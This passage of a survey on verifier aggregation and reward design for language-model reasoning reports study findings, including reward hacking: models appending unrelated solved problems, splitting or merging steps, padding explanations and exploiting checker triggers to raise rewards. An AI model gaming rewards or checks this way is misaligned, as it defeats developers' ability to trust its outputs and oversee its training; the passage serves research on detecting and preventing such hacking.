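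The table also shows that picking the highest score can be worse than ignoring the scores. One reason is that a single overrated solution can be picked, whereas it would hardly affect a vote. If a verifier gives 2% of wrong solutions a near-perfect score, the chance that at least one of 16 wrong solutions gets such a score is 28%, and for 64 it is 73%. Drawing more solutions therefore makes the problem worse.

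Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derive the best way to use both signals. As with verdicts on a single step, Bayes' theorem leads to a weighted vote. The weight of each solution depends on how much more likely its PRM score is for a correct solution than for a wrong one, and on how reliable the solver is. Low scores should get a negative weight, so that a bad solution counts against its answer. A simple version of the rule is

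weight = log [p / (1 − p)] − log [b / (1 − b)]

where p is the PRM score and b is the score at which a solution counts for nothing. Suppose b is 0.5, three solutions reach one answer with scores of 0.2 each, and a fourth reaches another with 0.55. Adding up the raw scores favours the first answer by 0.6 to 0.55. The calibrated weights add up to −4.2 for the first answer and 0.2 for the second.

The next table shows accuracy on MATH with 32 solutions per problem, averaged over five solvers.

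| PRM | Highest score | Most common answer | Vote weighted by raw score | Vote with calibrated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-PRM800K | 52.7 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Mistral | 58.3 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-DeepSeek | 58.9 | 57.1 | 59.7 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5-PRM-7B | 61.8 | 57.1 | 60.8 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 65.3 | 59.2 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

Whether picking the solution with the highest score beats voting depends on the PRM, and here it did worse only with the weakest one. Adding the answer counts helped less the better the PRM was on its own, and the gain fell from 4.9 points in the first row to 0.6 in the last. Voting doesn't use the PRM, so its column should be constant, and the 59.2 in the last row suggests that some of the solutions used for that row were different.

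Once the weights are set, all these methods use the same amount of compute except plain voting, which needs no PRM. Setting the weights took 1,000 questions with known answers.

### One open-ended judge or many structured checks?

A judge can use its budget for a list of separate checks or for one open-ended analysis. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with the same judge, gpt-oss-120b. Small open models wrote four solutions to each problem. If the solutions gave different answers, the judge saw one solution for each answer, but not how many solutions had given that answer.

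In the structured version, the judge had to quote every fact a solution relied on, mark whether the solution used it correctly, and then mark whether each condition of the method held. A fixed rule accepted only solutions with no objection. In the open-ended version, the judge reasoned freely and named the best answer, or none.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of four answers | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
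| Structured checks by the solver itself | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| Structured checks by gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| Open-ended judgment by gpt-oss-120b | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Perfect choice among the four | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

The open-ended judge was more accurate on all three sets. It also used fewer tokens, adding 21% to 69% to the tokens used for the solutions, compared with 44% to 100% for the structured checks. The structured judge rarely accepted a wrong solution, but the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 86.7% on GSM8K to 25.0% on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Agrawal and colleagues designed the structured method and report its worse performance as a negative result.

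A model that checks itself does worse than a vote because its approval is too weak as evidence to overturn a clear majority. On the development problems, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time and an answer with one vote 9.7%. The odds differ by a factor of about 32, so a judge must be at least 32 times as likely to approve a correct solution as a wrong one for its approval to justify overturning a 3 to 1 vote. That ratio was 1.6 for the solvers judging their own work on GSM8K and 47.5 for gpt-oss-120b.

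The test lacks two baselines. One is a vote over eight solutions, which would probably not have closed the gap, since the fourth solution added at most 1.4 points. The other is gpt-oss-120b solving the problems itself. It is almost ten times the size of the largest solver, so it might have scored higher that way than as a judge.

Separate checks have done better than a plain judge on whole proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* reports that specialised prompts raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on ProofBench from 75.5% to 85.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed proofs the model rejects and the share of sound proofs it accepts. The plain judge made fewer calls, so some of the gain may come from the extra calls.

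Several models can also solve the problem instead of judging solutions. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions and used the most common answer among four different models to choose one. On OlympiadBench this was right 72.6% of the time, against 65.4% for self-consistency and 62.2% for a single model scoring the candidates. Some of the other models may be better solvers than Qwen3-235B, and the main comparison does not include the best of them answering alone. Liu also tested panels of the same size and average accuracy, and attributes the gain to the models making different mistakes.

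### Theoria against two plain judges

*Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) provides one of the few comparisons with 2026 frontier models. In this system, a model rewrites a solution as a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. Each change between states must be justified by a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. A separate judge for each type of justification decides whether it covers the entire change. The system declines to answer if an objection survives a filter that removes pedantic ones and the argument can't be repaired.

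Like pseudo-formalization, this format would put the premise and the conclusion of step 2 in the f(n) example side by side.

The main test used 185 expert-level questions from a checked version of Humanity's Last Exam. Saldivar and Slivinski also had Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 each give every answer a single confidence score, and accepted the 105 highest-scoring answers to match Theoria's coverage.

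| Accepted by | Answers accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Theoria | 105 | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus | 105 | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 105 | 93.3% |
| At least two of the three | 109 | 93.6% |
| Theoria and Claude Opus | 77 | 96.1% |
| Theoria and GPT-5.5 | 86 | 95.3% |

Theoria did no better than a single score from a strong model, and a majority vote of Theoria and two plain judges barely beat the best of the three. Requiring two of them to agree raised precision but left more questions unanswered. The paper doesn't report results for the two plain judges combined, but its other counts imply that they both accepted the same 80 or so answers, of which four were wrong. That is 95% precision, so adding a second plain judge would have helped about as much as adding Theoria.

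A further test shows why coverage matters. When Claude Opus could choose when to abstain, it accepted 148 answers, of which 90.5% were correct. Saldivar and Slivinski point out that it accepted 14 wrong answers, while Theoria accepted only nine. But Opus also accepted 52 answers that Theoria declined, and 42 of those were correct.

Theoria's step-by-step format found more planted errors than a single overall judgment, with GPT-5.5 as the judge in both cases. It caught 90 of 95 faulty proofs, while the single judgment caught 79. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, where the step-by-step format caught 29 of 32 and the single judgment caught 20. The two tied on arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems. However, the step-by-step format uses many calls for each proof, and the paper gives no costs. Running the single judgment several times and rejecting a proof if any run rejected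 it might have caught some of the same errors.

### Theoria against voting at equal tokens

Gupta and colleagues ran the same system on small open models and matched the cost. In their strongest setup, Qwen3-14B solved the problems and judged the steps, and gpt-oss-20b rewrote the solutions. They ran this setup three times on 100 GPQA science questions.

Theoria certified 105 of the 300 attempts (35% coverage), and 92 of those answers were right (87.6% precision). The solver's first answers were 56.3% accurate. Theoria used 44,761 output tokens per question, about eight times the 5,284 used by one ordinary attempt. Gupta and colleagues therefore had Qwen3-14B answer each question eight times and accepted an answer only if all eight attempts agreed. This also gave 35% coverage, and 29 of the 35 accepted answers were right (82.9%).

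The difference is 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the test doesn't show which method is better. Precision also ranged from 67.9% to 82.8% across four runs of the same system with Qwen3-14B in every role.

The results are also unclear for larger votes. A vote of 30 attempts used 1.57 times as many total tokens as Theoria. When all readable attempts agreed, the answer was right 92.7% of the time, at 41% coverage. But about one attempt in seven gave no readable answer. If unreadable attempts count as disagreement, accuracy falls back to 82.9%, at 35% coverage.

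Theoria's certificates also varied in accuracy. When it accepted an argument outright, 52 of 54 answers were right, compared with 40 of 51 when it first added a standard convention as an extra assumption. On the 2025 AIME, 18 of 19 certified answers were right, but 69 of the 90 attempts ended in a software or agent failure. On MATH-500, where the solver was already right 96.7% of the time, the system gained 1.8 points and left 13% of attempts unanswered.

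Many questions went unanswered for reasons unrelated to a judge's opinion. In a diagnostic run with Qwen3-14B in every role, 88 of 100 cases ran to completion. Of these, 52 produced an invalid rewrite that never reached a judge, and in another 15 the rewriting model rejected the solution. A common fault was putting a label where the answer belonged. In a separate comparison, using gpt-oss-20b for the rewriting raised coverage from 14.5% to 30.0%. Much of the budget therefore went to converting the argument into the required format rather than judging it.

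The certified arguments were also less reliable than their answers. Outside models audited the 105 arguments without seeing the correct answers and accepted between 61.0% and 67.6% of them, depending on how Gupta and colleagues combined the models' verdicts. One auditor rejected 25 arguments that reached the right answer. Some of those rejections may be mistaken, because the auditors saw a shortened version of each argument and no human checked their verdicts.

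The study did not test tools, because the judges could not run code or use computer algebra. Gupta and colleagues also did not try a single judge with the same token budget, the baseline that matched Theoria in the frontier test.

### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the main comparisons between a combination and a single verifier. Where the researchers tested no single verifier, it gives the result for voting instead.

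| Study | Unit judged | Combination | Best single verifier | Equal cost? | Result for the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM | Step | Analysis and code, 80.5 | Analysis only, 79.3 | No, code is extra | Slightly better |
| *Safe* | Answer | PRM and Lean, 60.0% | PRM, 58.1% | No | Slightly better |
| Huang and colleagues | Proof | Up to seven checks, 0.849 | One check, 0.780 | No | Better |
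| Kohli | Sentence pair or chatbot response | Majority of nine judges | Best judge | No | 6.5 points worse to 0.2 better |
| Shu | Program | Panel, with tests on close votes, 85.6% | Best judge, 87.2% | No | Worse |
| Weaver, MATH500 | Answer | Weighted verifiers, 93.4% | Best reward model, 94.4% | No | Slightly worse |
| Weaver, GPQA | Answer | Weighted verifiers, 72.1% | Best judge, 61.1% | No | Better |
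| Saldivar and Slivinski | Answer | Two of three systems, 93.6% | GPT-5.5, 93.3% | No | About equal |
| Agrawal and colleagues, MATH-500 | Answer | Structured checks, 62.3% | Open-ended judge, 66.0% | No, the checks cost more | Worse |
| Montgomery and colleagues, AIME 2025 | Answer | Score and answer counts, 69.1% | Highest score, 60.8% | Yes | Better |
| Kuang and colleagues | Answer | PRM and answer counts, 57.6% to 65.9% | Highest PRM score, 52.7% to 65.3% | Yes, after calibration | 0.6 to 4.9 points better |
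| Singhi and colleagues | Answer | Repeated checks | None; voting instead | Yes | Worse at small budgets, better at large ones |
| Gupta and colleagues | Answer | Typed step judges, 87.6% | None; voting, 82.9% | Yes, in output tokens | Unresolved |

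## What happens when a model is trained on the combined verdicts?

Developers can use combined verdicts as labels to train a new verifier, or as rewards to train the model that writes the solutions. Training on these rewards can change that model, whereas choosing among its finished solutions does not.

Using the combined verdicts as labels to train a new verifier, as with the small model that learned to predict Weaver's scores, is safer than using them as rewards. The labelled solutions already exist, so the old verifiers' error rates stay the same, and the main risk is that the new verifier learns their mistakes. Rewards change the solutions that the model produces, making every kind that the verifiers accept more common, including the faulty kinds.

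Suppose on a hard problem, 2% of a model's solutions are sound, 5% contain an error that every verifier on the panel misses, and 93% contain an error that the panel catches. If training makes all accepted solutions more common by the same factor until the panel accepts everything, 29% of the solutions will be sound (2 out of 7) and 71% will contain the unnoticed error. The model is better than before, but the panel now catches none of the flawed solutions, down from 95%, even though the verifiers haven't changed.

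### Votes on steps as labels

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, wanted step labels for training a PRM without paying annotators or needing reference answers. They worked as follows:

1. Qwen2.5-14B wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 maths problems.
2. Qwen3-32B checked every solution 16 times, giving a verdict on each step.
3. The majority of the 16 verdicts on a step became its label.
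4. The team picked, at random, one of the 16 written checks that agreed with the majority on every step.
5. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on about 63,000 of these checks. One version learned to output only the verdicts, and another to write out its reasoning before each verdict.

For comparison, they also trained PRMs on checks chosen in other ways. The table shows the scores on ProcessBench.

| Source of the training checks | PRM, verdicts only | PRM with written reasoning |
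|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, which the model then criticised and revised | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| 16 checks, vote on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| 16 checks, vote on the whole solution, then revision | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| 16 checks, vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| One check with the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Voting on each step worked best for both versions. Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps without seeing the automatic labels. The votes matched their labels on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for single checks. Voting therefore removed more than half of the disagreements, which suggests that many of the verifier's mistakes were random. The PRM's score rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because a model trained on thousands of noisy labels already averages out some of the noise.

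Votes produced a better PRM than checks made with the reference answer. Rahman and colleagues think this is because the answer biases the verifier, which then approves flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and rejects sound steps in solutions that don't. For the PRM that outputs only verdicts, the gain over reference answers was just 1.1 points, so it is safer to conclude that votes can replace reference answers than that they work better.

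The method also worked without a stronger verifier. When Qwen2.5-14B did the checking, the score rose from 61.8 with single checks to 65.1 with votes. But 16 checks take about 16 times as much compute as one, and the team did not test whether single checks on many more solutions would have worked as well.

A majority vote increases the error rate on steps that the verifier usually gets wrong, as in the nine-run example. If the verifier accepts a flawed step, like step 2 of the f(n) example, on 75% of its runs, a majority vote over 16 runs mislabels the step about 97% of the time, and the new PRM learns to accept such steps.

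### The same PRMs as rewards

The team then used the PRMs to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, here 16. The PRM reads each one step by step and gives it a reward r of 1 or 0, according to its final verdict. The training signal for a solution is

(r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

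so solutions with above-average rewards become more likely. The baseline was answer checking, which gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the reference. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on six maths benchmarks. The last column is calculated from the paper's results for 16 sampled solutions per problem.

| Reward | Verifier's ProcessBench score | Most probable solution | Average of 16 samples |
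|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 34.5 | 34.6 |
| Answer checking | – | 43.9 | 41.4 |
| PRM, verdicts only | 67.5 | 44.1 | 40.3 |
| PRM with written reasoning | 65.7 | 47.4 | 45.2 |

The PRM with written reasoning beat answer checking by about 3.5 points on both measures, possibly because it withholds the reward from some solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. But the benchmarks count only final answers, so they don't show whether the model's steps became sounder.

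The PRM with the higher ProcessBench score was the worse reward in training. Other work suggests that accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how well a verifier works as a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning. In one of them, a much more accurate answer checker improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

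The experiment doesn't show how much the voting contributed to the reward, because both PRMs in the table were trained on step-by-step votes and the team did not train a model against a PRM trained on single checks. The team did include an important control, a coin-flip reward, which produced no improvement. In an earlier study that Gupta and Joshi discuss, random rewards raised the same base model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21 points, which casts doubt on many apparent gains from new rewards.

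Rahman and colleagues also tried using a vote as the reward, counting a solution as correct if it gave the group's most common answer. This worked about as well as answer checking at first but collapsed after 150 training steps, because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. A frozen PRM avoids this failure because its verdict doesn't depend on the other solutions. Rahman and colleagues did not test a vote over 16 verifier runs as a reward.

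### How the model exploited the rewards

Reward hacking means getting a higher reward without doing the task better. Rahman and colleagues found three forms of it.

The model answered the given problem incorrectly, then added an unrelated problem and solved it. In one example, it followed a wrong answer to a question about walking speed with a simple matrix multiplication, and the PRM gave the whole response a reward of 1. Accuracy on the benchmarks fell to nearly zero. The team fixed this by rewarding only responses that had exactly one answer and no text after it.

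**Splitting steps.** One version of the reward included the share of steps that the PRM marked correct:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × final verdict

A failed solution with one bad step out of five gets a reward of 0.32. If the model splits the good steps so that the solution has 20 steps in total, the same mathematics gets 0.38. During training, the model went from using 19 steps on one problem to using 39. This reward scheme was the worst of those that used step verdicts.

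**Merging steps.** Another version, from earlier work, divided each step's reward by the number of steps. The model then put its whole solution into one step, as also happened in Xie and colleagues' experiment with step-wise rubrics.

The step verdicts worked best when training reinforced only the correct steps of solutions that did better than average and discouraged only the wrong steps of those that did worse. This method reached 44.0% on MATH-500 and two years of the AIME, compared with 41.1% when training applied the final verdict to every step. It also needed a penalty to stop the model from adding steps, because the PRM found few errors in very long solutions.

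The team trained three kinds of verifier on the voted data: the two PRMs and a model that judged only the whole solution. The policy (the model being trained) learned to exploit each of them by appending solved problems, taking 50 to 100 training steps with the PRMs and about 400 with the whole-solution verifier. A vote among the three would therefore probably not have stopped this first exploit, but a simple rule about the format did.

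### Mistakes shared by a whole group

Because GRPO compares solutions to the same problem, it matters whether a verifier makes the same mistake on several of them. Suppose three solutions in a group of eight are sound and the other five contain the invalid generalisation in step 2. If the verifier misses each faulty step independently 30% of the time, it accepts one or two of the five, so the sound solutions still get above-average rewards.

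If the verifier always misses the error, all eight solutions get the same reward and the model learns nothing. If it also wrongly rejects one sound solution, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation 0.33. The rejected solution then gets a training signal of −2.6, while the other seven, including all five faulty ones, get +0.4, so training makes the invalid generalisation more likely.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this clustering of errors. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote eight solutions to each of 24,998 maths problems, and simple programs compared the final answers with the reference. The programs' errors on solutions to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53. The eight solutions therefore provide only 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent pieces of evidence, by the formula for effective votes.

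Answers to the same problem tend to be written in the same form. If a program can't interpret square roots, it will probably misjudge every solution whose answer contains one. The correlation was 0.69 for answers with roots and close to zero for answers that included a unit in words. Some of the overall correlation may be due to some problems being harder than others, an effect Xin did not separate out.

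Xin argues that adding verifiers would not help, because the correlation is between solutions, not verifiers. This is right if the new verifiers have trouble with the same kinds of answer. The four programs in the study would have made a poor panel, since any two disagreed about which solutions were above average in at most 0.83% of groups. But a verifier that can read square roots would correct the whole group at once. Xin suggests choosing the best verifier for each kind of answer instead of voting. This method was right 97.1% of the time on the 55.6% of answers it covered, though Xin chose the verifiers using the same labels that measured their accuracy.

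Xin's study covers final answers, not steps, and includes no training run. The training experiments that Gupta and Joshi review suggest that correlated errors within a group are not harmful in themselves. In one study on programming, reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered the score by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Errors that affect a random selection of problems probably cancel out over a long run, but a blind spot pushes the model in the same direction on every problem where the mistake can occur.

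Gupta and Joshi conclude that the effect of a checker's errors depends mostly on whether the model can learn to trigger them. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another experiment, on arithmetic, the checker wrongly accepted responses that contained the word "python". Training with this checker gave 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a correct one.

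### Rewarding claims that a program can check

Training can avoid a learned judge's blind spots by rewarding only claims that a program can check. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, call this verifiable process supervision and test it mainly on chess. They first trained a model on 10,000 examples to analyse three candidate moves in a fixed format before choosing one. For each move, the model states whether the move captures a piece or gives check, how play might continue and how likely the player is to win. A simple program can extract these claims and check them against the rules of chess and the analysis of Stockfish, a strong chess engine.

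The model then gets a reward for its format, its final move and its claims:

reward = format + move + λ · (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … )

Here r is the score from 0 to 1 for one type of claim, w is its weight and λ sets how much the claims count overall. The weights change during training so that the model works most on what it does worst. For each type of claim, the system keeps a running average μ of recent scores and sets the weight in proportion to

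exp((1 − μ) / T)

where T controls how strongly the weights differ. If T is 0.5 and the model averages 0.9 on captures and 0.4 on win rates, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73. A minimum weight keeps the model from neglecting what it has already learned.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on chess and for Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, where a program checked the arithmetic and whether the final answer matched the reasoning.

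| Training | Chess: best move | Chess: move matches own analysis | GSM8K: right answer | GSM8K: correct arithmetic | GSM8K: answer matches reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 21.2% | 96.1% | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Reward for the result | 53.4% | 72.1% | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Reward for the result and the claims | 53.6% | 97.8% | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

Rewarding only the result made the models much more accurate but also more likely to contradict their own reasoning. After this training, only 31.2% of another 8-billion-parameter model's chess moves matched its own analysis. Rewarding the claims as well fixed this but barely improved accuracy further.

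The reasoning measures in the table are close to what the model was rewarded for, so improvement on them is expected. Three LLM judges also preferred this method's explanations to those of an equally accurate model trained only on results, by 3.4 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. But the second model had never learned the fixed format, which may explain some of the difference. The adaptive weights seem to matter less than the checks. They reduced the error in estimated win rates by 15% compared with fixed weights when the model had first been trained on a million examples, but the gains were modest with 10,000.

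Kim, Wang and colleagues did not compare their reward with a learned PRM or judge. Their approach also requires someone to decide in advance which claims to check, and a program that checks only calculations would miss an invalid inference like step 2 of the f(n) example. Checks on written steps also can't cover reasoning that a model doesn't write down. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

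A model can exploit even an exact checking program if the program tests less than its developer intended. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models that satisfy a checker while avoiding the reasoning it was meant to test. Gupta and Joshi report that, on a benchmark where the task was to find a general rule, one model instead listed the answers case by case on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

### Does adding verifiers reduce reward hacking?

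A combination of verifiers can discourage a trick without catching it every time. Suppose a verifier accepts a trick 70% of the time and the model's average reward is 0.6. Training then favours the trick because it earns more than average. If a solution must also pass a second verifier with the same acceptance rate and independent errors, the trick succeeds only 49% of the time. Training now discourages it, unless false alarms also pull the average reward below 0.49. But if both verifiers accept the trick in the same cases, it still succeeds 70% of the time. On hard problems, where the average reward might be 0.1, training would favour the trick even at 49%.

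The arithmetic experiment with the word "python" supports the first part of this. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

Direct tests of panels are scarce. Early papers on ensembles of reward models, which *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites, found that they reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. For LLM judges, Gupta and Joshi list pooling as a remedy that researchers have not yet tested inside reinforcement learning. More evidence exists on rewards that combine a tool or an outcome check with another signal:

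- One system rewarded the most common answer only if Lean confirmed it. In one comparison, the trained model averaged 35.4% on nine benchmarks, against 35.6% after training with the true answers.
- Another used a tool whose approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Giving approved answers more weight in a vote beat plain voting for all 15 pairs of models and benchmarks, but discarding the rejected answers made the results worse.
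- A third used a PRM only when every solution in a group had failed the answer check. This avoided the hacking that occurred with the PRM as the main reward, which in one case lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 71% to 31%.

The effect of training also depends on how the developer combines the signals into a reward. If the developer adds a score for reasoning to a score for the result, a model can still earn points with plausible steps that don't lead to a correct result. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a programming method that rewards the reasoning only if the program works, and another method that reduces hacking of a PRM by basing the reward on the lowest step score, so the model gains little by adding easy steps. For medical questions, Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, combined the reward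 for the answer with penalties for skipping the reasoning or using an unusual format, and found less hacking.

Rubrics combine many criteria, but usually a single judge scores them all. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. At regular intervals, they checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They counted a mark as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

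With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model peaked at training step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gains. With the stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the model kept improving on HealthBench.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. They accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, assumed something the response never stated, or counted a passage on roughly the right topic as meeting the criterion. This doesn't prove that they were wrong about the same responses, but it suggests that combining their verdicts may help less. Adding judges also can't fix a gap in the rubric. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, judges who did not see the rubric tended to prefer the original model's answers.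 The trained model covered more of the points in the rubric, but its answers were less accurate and less concise.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a program allowed or blocked an action. The model had to name the features of the request that determined the decision. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so the researchers could compute the correct explanation for each and measure hacking exactly. Each training run used either the exact score or one of several flawed versions of it.

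One flawed verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so a model can always pass by naming almost every feature. After training, the model named eight features in a case where three were enough. Its reward reached 0.94 while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. With the exact score as the reward, the true score rose to 0.87. Random errors only weakened the learning, and an LLM judge did no harm because it still ranked better explanations above worse ones.

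This suggests that a lenient rule is riskier in training than a strict one. Gupta and Joshi cite a code-generation result that supports this. With the same gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong programs, a model scored 16.0 when most of the verifier's errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. Any-reject therefore seems a better starting point for a reward than majority rule, although it may leave few accepted solutions to learn from on hard problems.

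Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues also predicted which verifiers would cause problems. They wrote pairs of explanations of known quality, counted how often each verifier preferred the worse one, and checked whether it tended to score too high or too low. These results predicted the type of failure but did not reliably predict its size. A developer could test a panel the same way, but only for tricks that someone has thought to include.

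Developers have to keep checking during training to catch other tricks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model's responses every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A growing difference between their scores is a sign of hacking, while a constant difference may only mean that one judge is stricter.
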